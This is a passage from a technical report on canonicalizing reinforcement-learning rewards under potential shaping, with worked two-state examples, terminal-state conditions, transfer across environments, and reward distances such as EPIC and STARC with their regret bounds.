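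Skalse and colleagues leave open whether DARD can give the same output to two rewards that are not equivalent. It can't if there are finitely many states, γ is below 1 and the reward is defined for every triple (s, a, s′). Let K be the operator that replaces R(s, a, s′) with the average of R(S′, A, S″). DARD's output is R − γKR plus a shaping term. Since K only takes averages, it never increases the largest absolute reward, so I − γK has an inverse. K also turns the shaping term of any potential into the shaping term of an averaged potential, so I − γK maps the shaping subspace onto itself. If two rewards have the same output, I − γK sends their difference to a shaping term, so the difference is also a shaping term. DARD therefore gives each equivalence class a different output, but that output need not belong to the class. This can be enough for telling rewards apart, but not for replacing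 a reward with an equivalent one.

Nyanhongo and colleagues propose SRRD, which adds four averages to the three in mean-centering and arranges them so that each depends on s alone, on s′ alone, or on neither. In a task without terminal states, the whole correction is a shaping term and SRRD is a true projection if the starting and ending states of the sampled transitions have the same distribution. If the two distributions differ, as they can when the sample consists of short episodes from a fixed start, the functions of s and s′ need not match and the output can again leave the class.

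## When different projections rank policies the same way

The best policy for reward A is also the best policy for each of the representatives (−1/5, −1/10, 7/10, −2/5), (−3/8, −3/16, 7/16, −3/4) and (−1/8, 1/8, 5/8, −5/8), even though their entries make them look like three different tasks. Every other policy falls short of the best one by the same amount under all three.

Let C₁ and C₂ be two rules that change a reward only by potential shaping, so that C₁(R) = R − GΦ₁ and C₂(R) = R − GΦ₂ for some potentials Φ₁ and Φ₂. Write J, J₁ and J₂ for the expected returns under R, C₁(R) and C₂(R). Then for any two policies π and π′ with the same distribution of start states,

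J₁(π) − J₁(π′) = J₂(π) − J₂(π′) = J(π) − J(π′).

The shaping term GΦ₁ telescopes, so it contributes −E[Φ₁(s₀)] to the return of every policy, and J₁(π) = J(π) + E[Φ₁(s₀)]. The added constant cancels when we subtract one policy's return from another's, and the same holds for C₂.

The table gives the returns of the three example policies from state 1.

| Reward | Always stay | Move once, then stay | Always move |
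|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Least squares, equal weights | −2/5 | 3/5 | −2/5 |
| Least squares, "2 stay" tripled | −3/4 | 1/4 | −3/4 |
| Value levelling, random reference policy | −1/4 | 3/4 | −1/4 |

Each row is the top row plus the potential that the rule removed from state 1. In every row, moving once and then staying is better than either alternative by 1. Under the theorem, both regret and the order of policies therefore stay the same, whereas doubling a reward keeps the order but doubles every gap between policies.

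The proof doesn't require C₁ and C₂ to be linear, or even to give equivalent rewards the same output, so it covers the L∞ rule, anchor rules with a nonzero target, and a potential drawn at random.

The converse also holds in the two-state environment, where a rule that preserves every difference in return must change rewards by shaping alone. If d₁ and d₂ are the gains from leaving states 1 and 2, then the difference in return between "move once, then stay" and "always stay" is d₁, and the difference between "always move" and "move once, then stay" is (d₁ + 2d₂)/3. These two differences determine d₁ and d₂, which in turn determine the equivalence class.

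### Shaping is perpendicular to every change of policy

The return of a policy is the ordinary inner product of the reward with the policy's occupancy measure η. Occupancy measures obey a conservation law. For every state, the discounted number of departures equals the probability of starting there plus γ times the discounted number of arrivals. In terms of the matrix G, this is

Gᵀη = −μ₀,

where μ₀ lists the start probabilities. For an agent that starts in state 1 and always moves, η is (0, 4/3, 0, 2/3). Its inner product with the column of G for state 1 is −4/3 + 1/3 = −1, and with the column for state 2 it is 2/3 − 2/3 = 0.

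If two policies have the same start distribution, subtracting one conservation law from the other gives Gᵀ(η − η′) = 0. Every shaping term GΦ is therefore perpendicular to η − η′, so both policies get the same return from shaping. The occupancy measures themselves are not perpendicular to shaping, since a constant reward of 1 is a shaping term and its inner product with every occupancy measure in the example is 2.

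Starting from state 1, any policy's occupancy measure is a weighted average of the three in the table, so the possible occupancy measures form a triangle in the four-dimensional space of rewards. Two of its sides are (−2, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 1/3, −1, 2/3). The shaping subspace contains the two dimensions perpendicular to the triangle. A perpendicular component of the reward changes every policy's return by the same amount, so only the component parallel to the triangle makes returns differ between policies.

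The equal-weight representative is exactly the parallel component:

(−1/5, −1/10, 7/10, −2/5) = (1/10)(−2, 1, 1, 0) − (3/5)(0, 1/3, −1, 2/3).

Skalse and Abate prove that projecting onto the subspace parallel to the occupancy measures gives a canonicalization in any finite environment. Other weightings and other rules add a component perpendicular to that subspace, and a projection's weights determine which one. The return is always an unweighted inner product, so this component shifts every policy's return by the same amount, and the weights don't affect the ranking.

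### Agreement beyond average returns

From a fixed start state, shaping changes the return of every trajectory by the same amount, so it shifts the distribution of returns without changing its shape. Ranking policies by the variance of their returns, or by their worst 5% of returns, therefore also gives the same result for every representative.

This stronger agreement fails if the start state is random, because the shift differs between start states. Suppose the agent is equally likely to start in either state and always stays there. Under reward A, its return is 0 or 2, with a variance of 1. Under the equivalent reward (0, 1, 0, −2), its return is always 0. Both rewards still rank policies the same way by average return.

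Many learning algorithms also give the agent a bonus for acting randomly. The bonus depends on the policy, not the reward, so the sum of return and bonus shifts by a constant too, and every representative leads to the same best policy. Skalse and Abate prove a matching result for agents that choose each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its value. Two rewards produce the same behaviour in such an agent exactly when they differ only by shaping and next-state redistribution. Doubling the reward changes the behaviour by making the agent act less randomly.

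### Comparing different starting points

The theorem applies only to policies that start in the same way, so it doesn't cover the choice of the agent's starting state. Under reward A, the best policy earns 1 from state 1 and 2 from state 2, so state 2 is better by 1. State 2's advantage is 4/5 under the equal-weight representative and 1/2 under value levelling with random actions. Under the reward (0, 1, 0, −2), the best policy earns 1 from state 1 and 0 from state 2, so state 1 looks better.

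Canonicalization discards the potential, but comparisons between starting states depend on it. If the choice of start is part of the problem, the designer can make it an action by adding a new state from which the agent goes to state 1 or state 2. Shaping then also changes the rewards for these two transitions, and all representatives agree again.

Skalse and Abate show that if two rewards rank all policies the same way under one start distribution shared by all policies, they also do so under any other. This requires every state to be reachable, since returns don't depend on rewards in states the agent can never visit.

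### Episodes that end

Many tasks end when the agent reaches a terminal state, such as the end of a game. The telescoping sum then leaves a term γᵀΦ(s_T), where T is the number of steps in the episode and s_T is the final state. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) attributes the resulting problem to the agent's ability to affect its final state, which makes this term depend on the agent's actions.

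Consider an agent with two options and a discount factor of 0.9. Quitting pays 0 and ends the episode. Continuing pays −0.1 and returns the agent to the same choice. Quitting is better, because continuing for ever has a return of −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1. Now add shaping with a potential of −2:

| Reward | Quit at once | Continue for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | −1.0 |
| Potential −2 everywhere, terminal state included | 0.2 | 1.0 |
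| Potential −2, but 0 in the terminal state | 2.0 | 1.0 |

If the potential is −2 everywhere, including the terminal state, shaping adds 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2 to the reward at each step. The agent that continues receives this bonus forever, while the agent that quits receives it once, so the preference reverses. Setting the terminal potential to 0 raises the bonus for quitting to 2 and restores the original gap of 1.

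The potential in the faulty version only adds 0.2 to every reward. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that Sun and colleagues' earlier analysis of constant shifts omitted the condition on terminal states, and that such a shift can therefore change the optimal policy.

Another way to see the condition is to give the terminal state a transition to itself with reward 0, so that the task never ends. The theorem still applies to this version. If the agent kept collecting the shaping term on the loop, quitting would earn 0.2 at first and another 0.2 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 1.8 afterwards, for the correct total of 2. Ending the episode discards the 1.8. If the terminal potential is 0, the shaping term on the loop is also 0, so nothing is discarded.

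A projection for such a task must therefore leave the terminal state's column out of G. In the quitting example, the remaining column is (−1, −0.1), and least squares with equal weights turns the original reward (0, −0.1) into about (0.0099, −0.0990). Quitting is still better by 1. If the terminal state's column stays in, there are two free potentials for two transitions, and potentials of 1 for the choice state and 10/9 for the terminal state fit the reward exactly. The projected reward is then (0, 0), which no longer favors quitting. A neural network that learns potentials by least squares can have the same problem if nothing fixes its output at the end of an episode. The method in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* overrides the learned potential with 0 in every terminal state.

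Value levelling meets the condition if the value function is 0 in terminal states, as is conventional. Mean-centering generally doesn't, because its potential in state s is, up to sign, r(s) + γm/(1 − γ), where r(s) is the mean reward for leaving s and m is the overall mean. Even if r is 0 in the terminal state, the constant γm/(1 − γ) remains, and it adds different totals to long and short episodes.

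A terminal potential of zero is sufficient but not always necessary. Bahrpeyma's condition is that the leftover term must not depend on the agent's actions. For example, if every episode lasts exactly 20 steps and all possible final states have the same potential, the leftover term is the same for every policy and cancels when policies are compared.

Some designers deliberately break the rule that terminal potentials must be zero. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers tasks that give no reward until the agent reaches a goal. With a terminal potential of zero, every finite episode that misses the goal has the same total return, however close the agent came. The paper's method keeps nonzero potentials at the end to speed up learning, even though the best policy for the shaped reward may not be the best for the original. That trade-off is reasonable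 for temporary guidance, but not for a canonical reward, which has to stand in for the original.

A fixed time limit causes the same problem even without a terminal state. Suppose the agent in the two-state environment starts in state 1 and takes one step. Under reward A, staying and moving both earn 0. Under (0, 1, 0, −2), moving is better by 1, and under (−2, −3, 0, 0), another member of the class, staying is better by 1. A longer limit shrinks the leftover, but not always enough to make it negligible. At γ = 0.99, 13% of any difference in potential between the final states remains after 200 steps.

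Setting the potential to zero at the last step fixes this, but the potential then depends on time as well as on the state. The sum still telescopes because each state's potential has the same value when it is added as when it is subtracted. The representative then needs a separate reward for the last step. In the one-step task, the last-step version of (0, 1, 0, −2) gives a reward of 0 for moving out of state 1, which restores the tie. Müller and Kudenko apply the same rule when a training program cuts off episodes after a fixed number of steps.

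### Two ways for a canonicalization to fail

Apart from these boundary conditions, a badly fitted potential leaves the ranking of policies intact but can still produce a reward far from the canonical one. Suppose two laboratories fit a potential to reward A with equal weights, and one gets the potential of state 2 wrong by 1. Their outputs then differ by the column of G for state 2, (0, 1/2, −1/2, −1), up to sign. This difference has length √1.5 ≈ 1.22, more than the correct representative's length of 0.84. Yet every policy that starts in state 1 has the same return under both outputs, and the return of every policy that starts in state 2 shifts by the same amount, 1.

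Training an agent on the output therefore can't show whether the fit succeeded, since even a random potential would pass. DARD has the opposite problem. It gives equivalent rewards the same output, but that output can rank some policies differently from the original reward. A canonicalization needs to give equivalent rewards the same output and also preserve how they rank policies.

Processing a reward after a valid projection can also change how it ranks policies. Reinforcement learning programs often clip rewards to lie between −1 and 1. Clipping does not change reward A or its equal-weight representative, but it turns the representative (0, 1, 0, −2) into (0, 1, 0, −1). Under the clipped reward, always moving from state 1 earns 4/3 − 2/3 = 2/3 and always staying earns 0, although the two policies tie under reward A. Dividing a reward by its length is safer because it rescales the gaps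 between policies without changing their order.

### When outcomes are random

Suppose moving out of state 1 works only half the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The environment now has five transitions, in the order "1 stay", "1 move" when it succeeds, "1 move" when it fails, "2 stay" and "2 move". Adding (0, 1, −1, 0, 0) to a reward gives the agent 1 more when the move succeeds and 1 less when it fails, so the expected reward for moving is unchanged, and so is the return of every policy.

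This change is next-state redistribution, not shaping, because any shaping term gives the same reward for staying in state 1 as for slipping back to it. A projection that removes only shaping therefore gives different representatives to two rewards that rank all policies the same way. The space of rewards has five dimensions, two of shaping and one of redistribution, so the representatives span three dimensions even though only two affect how policies are ranked.

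Skalse and Abate count the dimensions for the general case, where each triple of state, action and next state has its own reward. Redistribution accounts for |S||A|(|S| − 1) dimensions and shaping for |S|. No nonzero reward belongs to both, so |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions remain. Skalse and Abate also prove that two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment exactly when shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number can turn one into the other.

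The agreement theorem extends to rules that use redistribution as well as shaping. Like shaping terms, redistribution terms are perpendicular to the differences between occupancy measures. They are also perpendicular to every occupancy measure, so they leave each policy's expected return unchanged, though they can change the spread of returns around it. For example, adding (0, 1, −1, 0, 0) to a reward of zero makes the return random for an agent that tries to leave state 1, so a designer who dislikes variance would no longer be indifferent between policies.

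One can remove the duplicates by replacing each reward with its average over the possible next states and then removing the shaping. The averages depend on the transition probabilities, so the representative is specific to one environment. Let reward B be 1 when the move out of state 1 succeeds, −2 when it slips, and 0 otherwise. In the slippery environment, the average reward for moving out of state 1 is −1/2, so always staying is best. If someone then repairs the floor so that every move succeeds, moving once and then staying earns 1 under reward B, while always staying earns 0. The averaged reward for moving is still −1/2, so it ranks the two policies in the wrong order. Removing only the shaping keeps the correct order in both environments, because the telescoping sum doesn't depend on the dynamics.

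The designer therefore has to choose between a canonical form with no duplicates in one environment and one that is valid in many. Skalse and colleagues want no duplicates, so they recommend using the transition probabilities of the environment in which the reward will be evaluated. This works if the designer still has the original reward, because nobody can recover the separate rewards for success and slipping from the averages.

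Skalse and Abate illustrate the danger with a grid in which an agent that steps right lands to the right, above right or below right with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each of these landings. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal, so both average 1. Landings on the left get the negatives of these values, and vertical steps get 0. The two rewards are therefore equivalent on the slippery grid, but if the agent's steps become reliable, the first favours going right and the second favours going left.

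### Changing the discount factor

A different discount factor also breaks the agreement, because shaping cancels only if the agent discounts at the rate used to compute the shaping. At γ = 1/2, reward A and (−2, −3, 0, 0) are equivalent. For an agent with γ = 0.1, moving once and then staying earns 0.11 under reward A, while always staying earns 0. Under (−2, −3, 0, 0), moving once and then staying earns −3 and always staying earns −2.22, so always staying is better.

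Skalse and Abate show that any change in the discount, however small, can be unsafe unless actions never affect where the agent goes. If the potential is large enough, two rewards that are equivalent at the old discount can come arbitrarily close to ranking policies in opposite orders at the new one. Choosing a canonical reward from the equivalence class doesn't help someone who inferred the reward from behaviour, since the true reward could be any other member of the class.

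### Angles between environments

In much of the literature on inverse reinforcement learning, rewards depend only on the state and the action. The shaping term of a potential is then

γE[Φ(s′) | s, a] − Φ(s),

where the expectation uses the environment's transition probabilities. Each environment therefore has its own shaping subspace, and a representative computed in one may be wrong in another even without redistribution.

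Suppose the agent in the two-state environment acts by pressing buttons labelled "stay" and "move", the rewards attach to the buttons, and someone swaps the wires so that each button has the other's effect. Starting from state 1, always pressing "stay" now takes the agent back and forth and earns 2/3 under reward A, while always pressing "move" keeps it in state 1 and earns 0. Under the representative (0, 1, 0, −2), the same policies earn 0 and 2, so their ranking reverses. This happens because the difference between the two rewards is a shaping term, and therefore harmless, only with the old wiring.

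*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) uses principal angles to measure how much the shaping subspaces of two environments differ. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector from one subspace and a vector from the other. Each later angle is found the same way among vectors perpendicular to the ones already chosen, until no dimensions are left. Constant rewards are shaping terms in every environment, so the smallest principal angle is always zero.

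With two states there is only one other angle. Apart from constants, the shaping subspace of the original environment contains the direction (−1, −3, 1, 3). With swapped buttons, the direction is (−3, −1, 3, 1). The cosine of the angle between them is 12/20 = 0.6, so the angle is about 53°. On the slippery floor, where moves out of state 1 fail half the time, the angle is about 8°. Leaving constants aside, the sine of the angle is the fraction of a removed shaping term's length that matters in the new environment, which is 80% with swapped buttons and 14% on the slippery floor.

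A small angle helps someone who wants to reuse a learned reward in a new environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study experts whose objective includes a bonus for random behaviour, which makes the best policy unique. They prove that the loss from optimizing one reward when another is the true one is at most a constant times the squared distance between the rewards' orthogonal projections. They use this to bound the loss in a new environment. With good enough data, the bound is proportional to D² sin²θ, where θ is the largest principal angle and D is the greatest distance between any two rewards under consideration. They also show that small changes in the transition probabilities produce small angles.

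This result is consistent with Skalse and Abate's proof that even a slight change in the dynamics can make a learned reward as wrong as possible, because the two results rest on different assumptions. Skalse and Abate allow redistribution and rewards of any size. If a slip happens with probability ε, raising the reward for slipping by K and lowering the reward for success to compensate leaves the average unchanged. If the probability then rises by δ, the average changes by Kδ/(1 − ε), which can be large for any δ if K is large enough. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider rewards that don't depend on the next state, and the factor D limits the size of those rewards. Their assumption is more realistic for a designer with a reasonable idea of how large the true rewards are.

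### Learning from several environments

Large angles make an unknown reward easier to identify. An expert's behaviour in one environment determines the reward up to that environment's shaping. If the same expert also acts in a second environment, the true reward must lie in both equivalence classes, so the remaining ambiguity is the intersection of the two shaping subspaces. Earlier work showed that two experts are enough to determine the reward up to a constant if the subspaces share only the constants, which one can check from the rank of a matrix.

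Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that passing this yes-or-no rank test is not enough when the expert's policy has to be estimated from a finite number of demonstrations. In their example, the agent moves between a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0, and γ is 0.9. In one environment, the next state is bad with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the other, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in the bad state raises it by a small amount β. The rank test succeeds for every positive β, but the agent has almost no influence in either environment, so its behaviour is almost equally consistent with the true reward and with its negative. In a third environment, where the agent can control its movement, a policy trained on the negative reward falls short by about 4.81.

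They replace the test with a bound. Suppose that both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward. Then its best policy in any environment whatever is within

ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)]

of optimal under the true reward. Here θ₂ is the second-smallest principal angle between the two environments, and η and σ are constants that depend on the bonus for randomness and on the problem. In the two-state example, sin²(θ₂/2) is 0.2 for swapped buttons and 0.005 for the slippery floor. With the same constants, demonstrations on swapped buttons would therefore give a guarantee about 39 times as tight as demonstrations on the slippery floor.

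The guarantee is a worst-case bound, and its constants can be very large. For the most common bonus, Shannon entropy, the bound contains the factor exp(2R/((1 − γ)τ)), where R is the largest absolute reward and τ is the size of the bonus. With R = τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million. The predicted trend still appeared in a windy grid world, where one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger wind increased the angle between the two environments, and the recovered rewards then worked better under a south wind and with shifted controls.

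An expert's demonstrations are more informative in some environments than in others. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm for choosing where to request them. For each available environment, the algorithm computes the orthogonal projection that removes the directions of reward that don't affect behaviour there, including shaping and rewards in unreachable states. It applies this projection to the data from that environment, so that sampling noise can't push the estimate in directions about which the data contain no information. The algorithm cycles through all the environments to get a first estimate, then repeatedly requests a demonstration in the environment expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

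Villin and colleagues prove that the error across the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. Any other environment can have an additional error that no amount of data removes, caused by directions of reward that matter in that environment but in none of the available ones.

The experiments used sets of ten random environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions, and controlled how much the environments differed using principal angles. Choosing between the environments brought no benefit when all ten had the same shaping subspace, but it mattered when the angles varied widely within a set. The table shows 100 times the largest loss over 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations.

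| Where the expert demonstrated | Angles similar across the set | Angles varied widely |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by expected information, no initial cycle | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Chosen by expected information after an initial cycle | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment throughout | 18.18 | 24.36 |

The version without the initial cycle did best, although the proof requires that cycle. On 100 random mazes, it was as accurate after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn was after 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which reveals that the reward is the same in every square it can reach.

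## When different projections disagree about how similar two rewards are

Two projections can lead to the same conclusions about every policy but different conclusions about which of two rewards is closer to a third. This matters to anyone who uses distances to check a learned reward against the true one or to group learned rewards by similarity.

### How to build a distance

The ordinary distance between two lists of rewards poorly predicts whether they lead to similar behaviour, even if neither contains any shaping. Skalse and colleagues point out that doubling a reward can move it arbitrarily far without changing the task. Conversely, a very small reward and its negative are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders.

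The usual remedy is to replace each reward with its representative, divide each representative by its length, and measure the distance between the results. If length comes from an inner product, the rescaled representatives lie on a sphere of radius 1. When the angle between them is θ, the distance is 2 sin(θ/2), so each determines the other. A representative that is zero everywhere has no direction, so it stays at zero.

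The EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) of Gleave and colleagues follows this recipe with mean-centering. Its last step uses the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

If that distribution is also used for mean-centering, both canonical rewards average zero, ρ is the cosine of the angle θ between them, and D = sin(θ/2). DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance) applies the same formula after its own canonicalization. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that can use any linear canonicalization that removes both shaping and next-state redistribution, any norm for rescaling, and any norm for measuring the difference between the rescaled rewards.

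All these distances obey the triangle inequality, so a proxy can be useful when the true reward is hard to query. Gleave and colleagues suggest building a proxy that is easier to query once and comparing learned rewards with it. If the proxy is within ε of the true reward, each measured distance is off by at most ε.

### A reversal in the two-state environment

Consider three rewards:

- R1 = (1, 0, 1, 0), which gives 1 for staying in either state
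- R2 = (−1, 0, 1, 0), which penalizes staying in state 1 and rewards staying in state 2
- R3 = (0.3, 0, 1.7, 0), which rewards staying in either state, but much more in state 2.

R3 equals R1 + 0.7 × R2. The table gives the representatives under least squares with equal weights and under mean-centering with uniform distributions.

| Reward | Least squares | Length | Mean-centering | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
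| R1 | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 1 | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 1 |
| R2 | (−0.9, 0.3, 0.9, −0.3) | 1.34 | (−0.75, 0.75, 0.75, −0.75) | 1.5 |
| R3 | (−0.13, −0.29, 1.13, −0.71) | 1.37 | (−0.025, 0.025, 1.025, −1.025) | 1.45 |

The representatives of R1 and R2 are perpendicular under both rules. This follows from symmetry, since swapping the labels of the two states leaves R1 unchanged and turns R2 into −R2. The tangent of the angle between R3 and R1 is therefore 0.7 times the length of R2 divided by the length of R1. Mean-centering makes R2 longer, which pulls R3 towards it. Two anchor rules, which set the rewards for moving or for staying to zero, go further in either direction:

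| Rule | Angle from R3 to R1 | Angle from R3 to R2 | Nearer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero on both moves | 35.0° | 55.0° | R1 |
| Least squares, equal weights | 43.2° | 46.8° | R1 |
| Mean-centering | 46.4° | 43.6° | R2 |
| Zero on both stays | 64.5° | 25.5° | R2 |

If R3 is R1 + c × R2, it becomes nearer to R2 than to R1 when c passes 0.667 under mean-centering and 0.745 under least squares. The two rules disagree between these values, so the example uses c = 0.7 to produce the reversal.

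In this example, R2 is a slightly better substitute for R3 than R1 is, so least squares puts the two in the wrong order. From state 1, the best policy under both R2 and R3 is to move once and then stay, which earns a return of 1.7 under R3. The best policy under R1 is to stay for ever, which earns only 0.6 under R3. A more demanding test finds the change of policy that loses the most return under R3 without lowering the return under the substitute. With R1 as the substitute, this loss is 82% of the range between the best and worst returns under R3. With R2 it is 78%, so neither is a good substitute. This one example doesn't show that mean-centering is the better rule in general.

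### A distance without representatives

One way to avoid choosing a projection is to pick a norm and define the distance between two equivalence classes as the smallest distance between their members. This works for norms such as L1 or L∞, where the shortest members of the classes may not be unique or may not form a subspace. For a weighted quadratic norm, it equals the distance between the orthogonal projections, which is a good reason to measure distances with the divergence-free representatives of Jenner and colleagues.

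However, the weights are still a choice, and scale needs separate treatment. If both rewards can be freely shaped and rescaled, the smallest distance is always zero, because every class can be shrunk towards the zero reward. One solution is to rescale each class so that its distance from the shaping subspace is 1. With a quadratic norm, this gives the same angle as before.

Gleave and colleagues tried another solution, which they call NPEC (Nearest Point in Equivalence Class). They hold one reward fixed, find the closest shaped and rescaled version of the other, and divide the distance between the two by the distance from the fixed reward to the equivalence class of zero. With a quadratic norm, the result is sin θ for angles up to 90° and 1 for all larger angles, so unrelated and opposite rewards get the same distance. In their 3 × 3 grid world, the NPEC distances from a reward called Penalty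 to the other rewards were all between 0.98 and 1.0, while the EPIC distances ranged from 0.66 to 1.0. With other norms, NPEC can also depend on which reward is held fixed.

NPEC was also slow and inaccurate when a neural network had to represent the potential. On a task where a point mass moves along a line, 25 comparisons took over eight hours, compared with 17 seconds for a quick version of EPIC, and NPEC estimated a distance of 0.58 between two equivalent rewards. NPEC is slow partly because it fits a new potential for every ordered pair, so comparing 100 rewards takes 9,900 fits. Projecting each reward once takes only 100 projections. Representatives are therefore useful for computation even when the distance is defined without them.

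Another approach that doesn't use representatives is to correlate the returns of the two rewards over a sample of episodes. If the start state is fixed and the horizon is infinite, shaping adds the same constant to every return, which doesn't affect the correlation. With random start states, however, shaping can change the correlation. Giving one start state a very large potential pushes the correlation towards 1 if the potential has the same sign under both rewards, and towards −1 if the signs are opposite. On the same point-mass task, this method gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards.

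### How far two projections can disagree

Any two norms on a finite-dimensional space differ by at most a constant factor, so a class with a short representative under one projection can't have an arbitrarily long one under another. In the two-state example, mean-centering leaves the squared length of R1 at 1 and raises that of R2 from 1.8 to 2.25, a factor of 1.25. These are the extreme cases, and for every other reward the factor lies between 1 and 1.25.

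A similar limit holds in environments of any size if least squares uses the product weights that match mean-centering. Let X be a least-squares representative, r(s) its mean reward for leaving s, and c(s) its mean reward for entering s. The overall mean of X is zero, and zero divergence requires r = γc. Mean-centering adds the shaping term γr(s′) − r(s), which is perpendicular to X and has a mean square of (1 + γ²)E[r²]. Since X itself contains r(s) and c(s′) as perpendicular components, its own mean square is at least

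E[r²] + E[c²] = (1 + 1/γ²)E[r²].

Dividing the added part by this lower bound gives γ², so mean-centering multiplies the squared length by at most 1 + γ².

A bound on how much switching projections changes the lengths of rewards also bounds how much it changes the angles between them. If switching multiplies squared lengths by factors between 1 and k², the tangent of half the angle between two rewards changes by a factor of at most k. In the two-state example, no angle can change by more than 6.4°, so the projections can rank two candidates differently only if the candidates' angles to the target are within 13° of each other. For γ near 1, the angle between two rewards under mean-centering can differ by up to about 20° from the angle under the matching least-squares projection.

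Other projections have much looser bounds. In the example, setting both stay rewards to zero multiplies squared length by between 2 and 10. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 increases the upper factor to almost 40,000. At that discount factor, the angle between R1 and R1 + 0.7 × R2 is 44.7° under least squares, 54.3° under mean-centering and 89.6° under the anchor rule. Such a bound always exists, but it may be too loose to be useful.

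### Bounds on regret

Skalse and colleagues ask what a distance should guarantee about behaviour. Let R be the true reward, R′ the reward that someone optimizes, and d the distance between them. They call a distance sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever R′ rates policy π′ at least as highly as π,

J(π) − J(π′) ≤ U × (max J − min J) × d,

where J is the return under R. Dividing by the range max J − min J turns the loss into a fraction of what was at stake. A distance is complete if there is also a positive constant L such that some change of policy approved by R′ loses at least L × (max J − min J) × d. Soundness ensures that a small distance is safe, and completeness ensures that a large distance reflects a real risk.

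Every STARC distance provably has both properties. For soundness, suppose that two rescaled representatives differ by at most δ on every transition. The returns of any policy then differ by at most δ/(1 − γ), so a change of policy that doesn't lower the return under one representative lowers it by at most 2δ/(1 − γ) under the other. The last step converts the length used for rescaling into the range of returns, which is possible because any reward that is nonzero after shaping and redistribution are removed has a positive range of returns.

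The proof of completeness uses the fact that occupancy measures fill a solid region of a flat subspace, so the region contains a small ball. If R and R′ point in different directions within the subspace, some diameter of the ball joins the occupancy measures of two policies with equal returns under R′ but unequal returns under R. The difference grows with the angle between those directions.

Soundness and completeness together determine the distance up to constants. If d₁ is complete with constant L₁ and d₂ is sound with constant U₂, the worst-case loss, as a fraction of the range, lies between L₁ × d₁ and U₂ × d₂. Hence d₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁) × d₂, and swapping the two distances gives a bound in the other direction. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody can improve on STARC distances without giving up one of these guarantees.

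### The criticism of EPIC

Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is neither sound nor complete in their sense, because it doesn't remove next-state redistribution. In the slippery version of the two-state environment, moving out of state 1 fails half the time. With transitions listed in the order "1 stay", "1 move" when it succeeds, "1 move" when it fails, "2 stay", "2 move", the rewards (0, 10, −10, 1, 0) and (0, 10, −10, −1, 0) share the large component (0, 10, −10, 0, 0), which averages to zero and never affects expected returns. The rest is reward A in the first and its negative in the second, so the two rewards rank policies in opposite orders. Yet they are only about 7° apart after least squares with equal weights removes the shaping.

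The theorem covers every linear rule that removes only shaping, so it applies to both orthogonal projection and mean-centering. It has no consequences when there is nothing to redistribute, as in the deterministic two-state environment with only the four possible transitions listed. There, every projection in this report that removes exactly the shaping terms gives a sound and complete distance, including the two that disagree about R3.

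EPIC has an upper bound on regret, but the bound is relative to the size of the reward function. Skalse and colleagues object that a reward function can be large even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same reward, so a loss that is small relative to the reward function may be everything the agent could have gained.

Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC for cases where the dynamics may change. They note that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments, because if the agent's actions affect neither its movements nor its rewards, all policies earn the same and regret is always zero. They also show what a distance tied to one environment might miss. In a 3 × 3 grid, two rewards called Path and Cliff have the same best policy when moves are reliable. When the agent can slip, the best policy for Cliff takes a detour to avoid the penalty for falling. The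 EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, even when EPIC correlates them only over the transitions of the reliable grid. STARC gets its lower bound by fixing the environment, which a user can't do without knowing where the agent will act.

### Why constants matter

Equivalence up to constants allows distances to order rewards differently, as the reversal shows. The constants can also make a guarantee empty. Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss from optimizing the wrong reward is at most

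16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and K measures how well the chosen distribution covers the transitions that the best policies make. In the two-state environment with equal weights, K is 4 and the factor in front of ‖R‖D is 128. For R3 and R1, the bound on the loss exceeds 40, although no policy can lose more than 1.7 under R3. With uniform coverage of 32 states and four actions, K can be as large as 4,096. At γ = 0.95 the factor then reaches 1.3 million.

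These bounds show that regret goes to zero as the distance does. Finding out whether a distance of 0.2 is better than one of 0.3 in practice requires measurement.

### The STARC experiment

Skalse and colleagues measured how well 223 quantities track regret in small random environments with 32 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.95. One was regret itself, and the others combined different canonicalizations with different norms for rescaling the rewards and for measuring the gap between them. In each environment, the researchers drew 16 pairs of random rewards. Such rewards are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the researchers also took 16 steps along the line from one reward in each pair to the other, and compared the starting reward with the reward at each step. This gave 49,152 comparisons from 3,072 independently drawn pairs.

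The regret for each comparison is the average of two losses. Each loss is how much the best policy for one reward loses under the other reward, as a fraction of the range of returns. The table shows the correlation between this regret and some of the distances. In the last column, the gap weights each transition by its probability.

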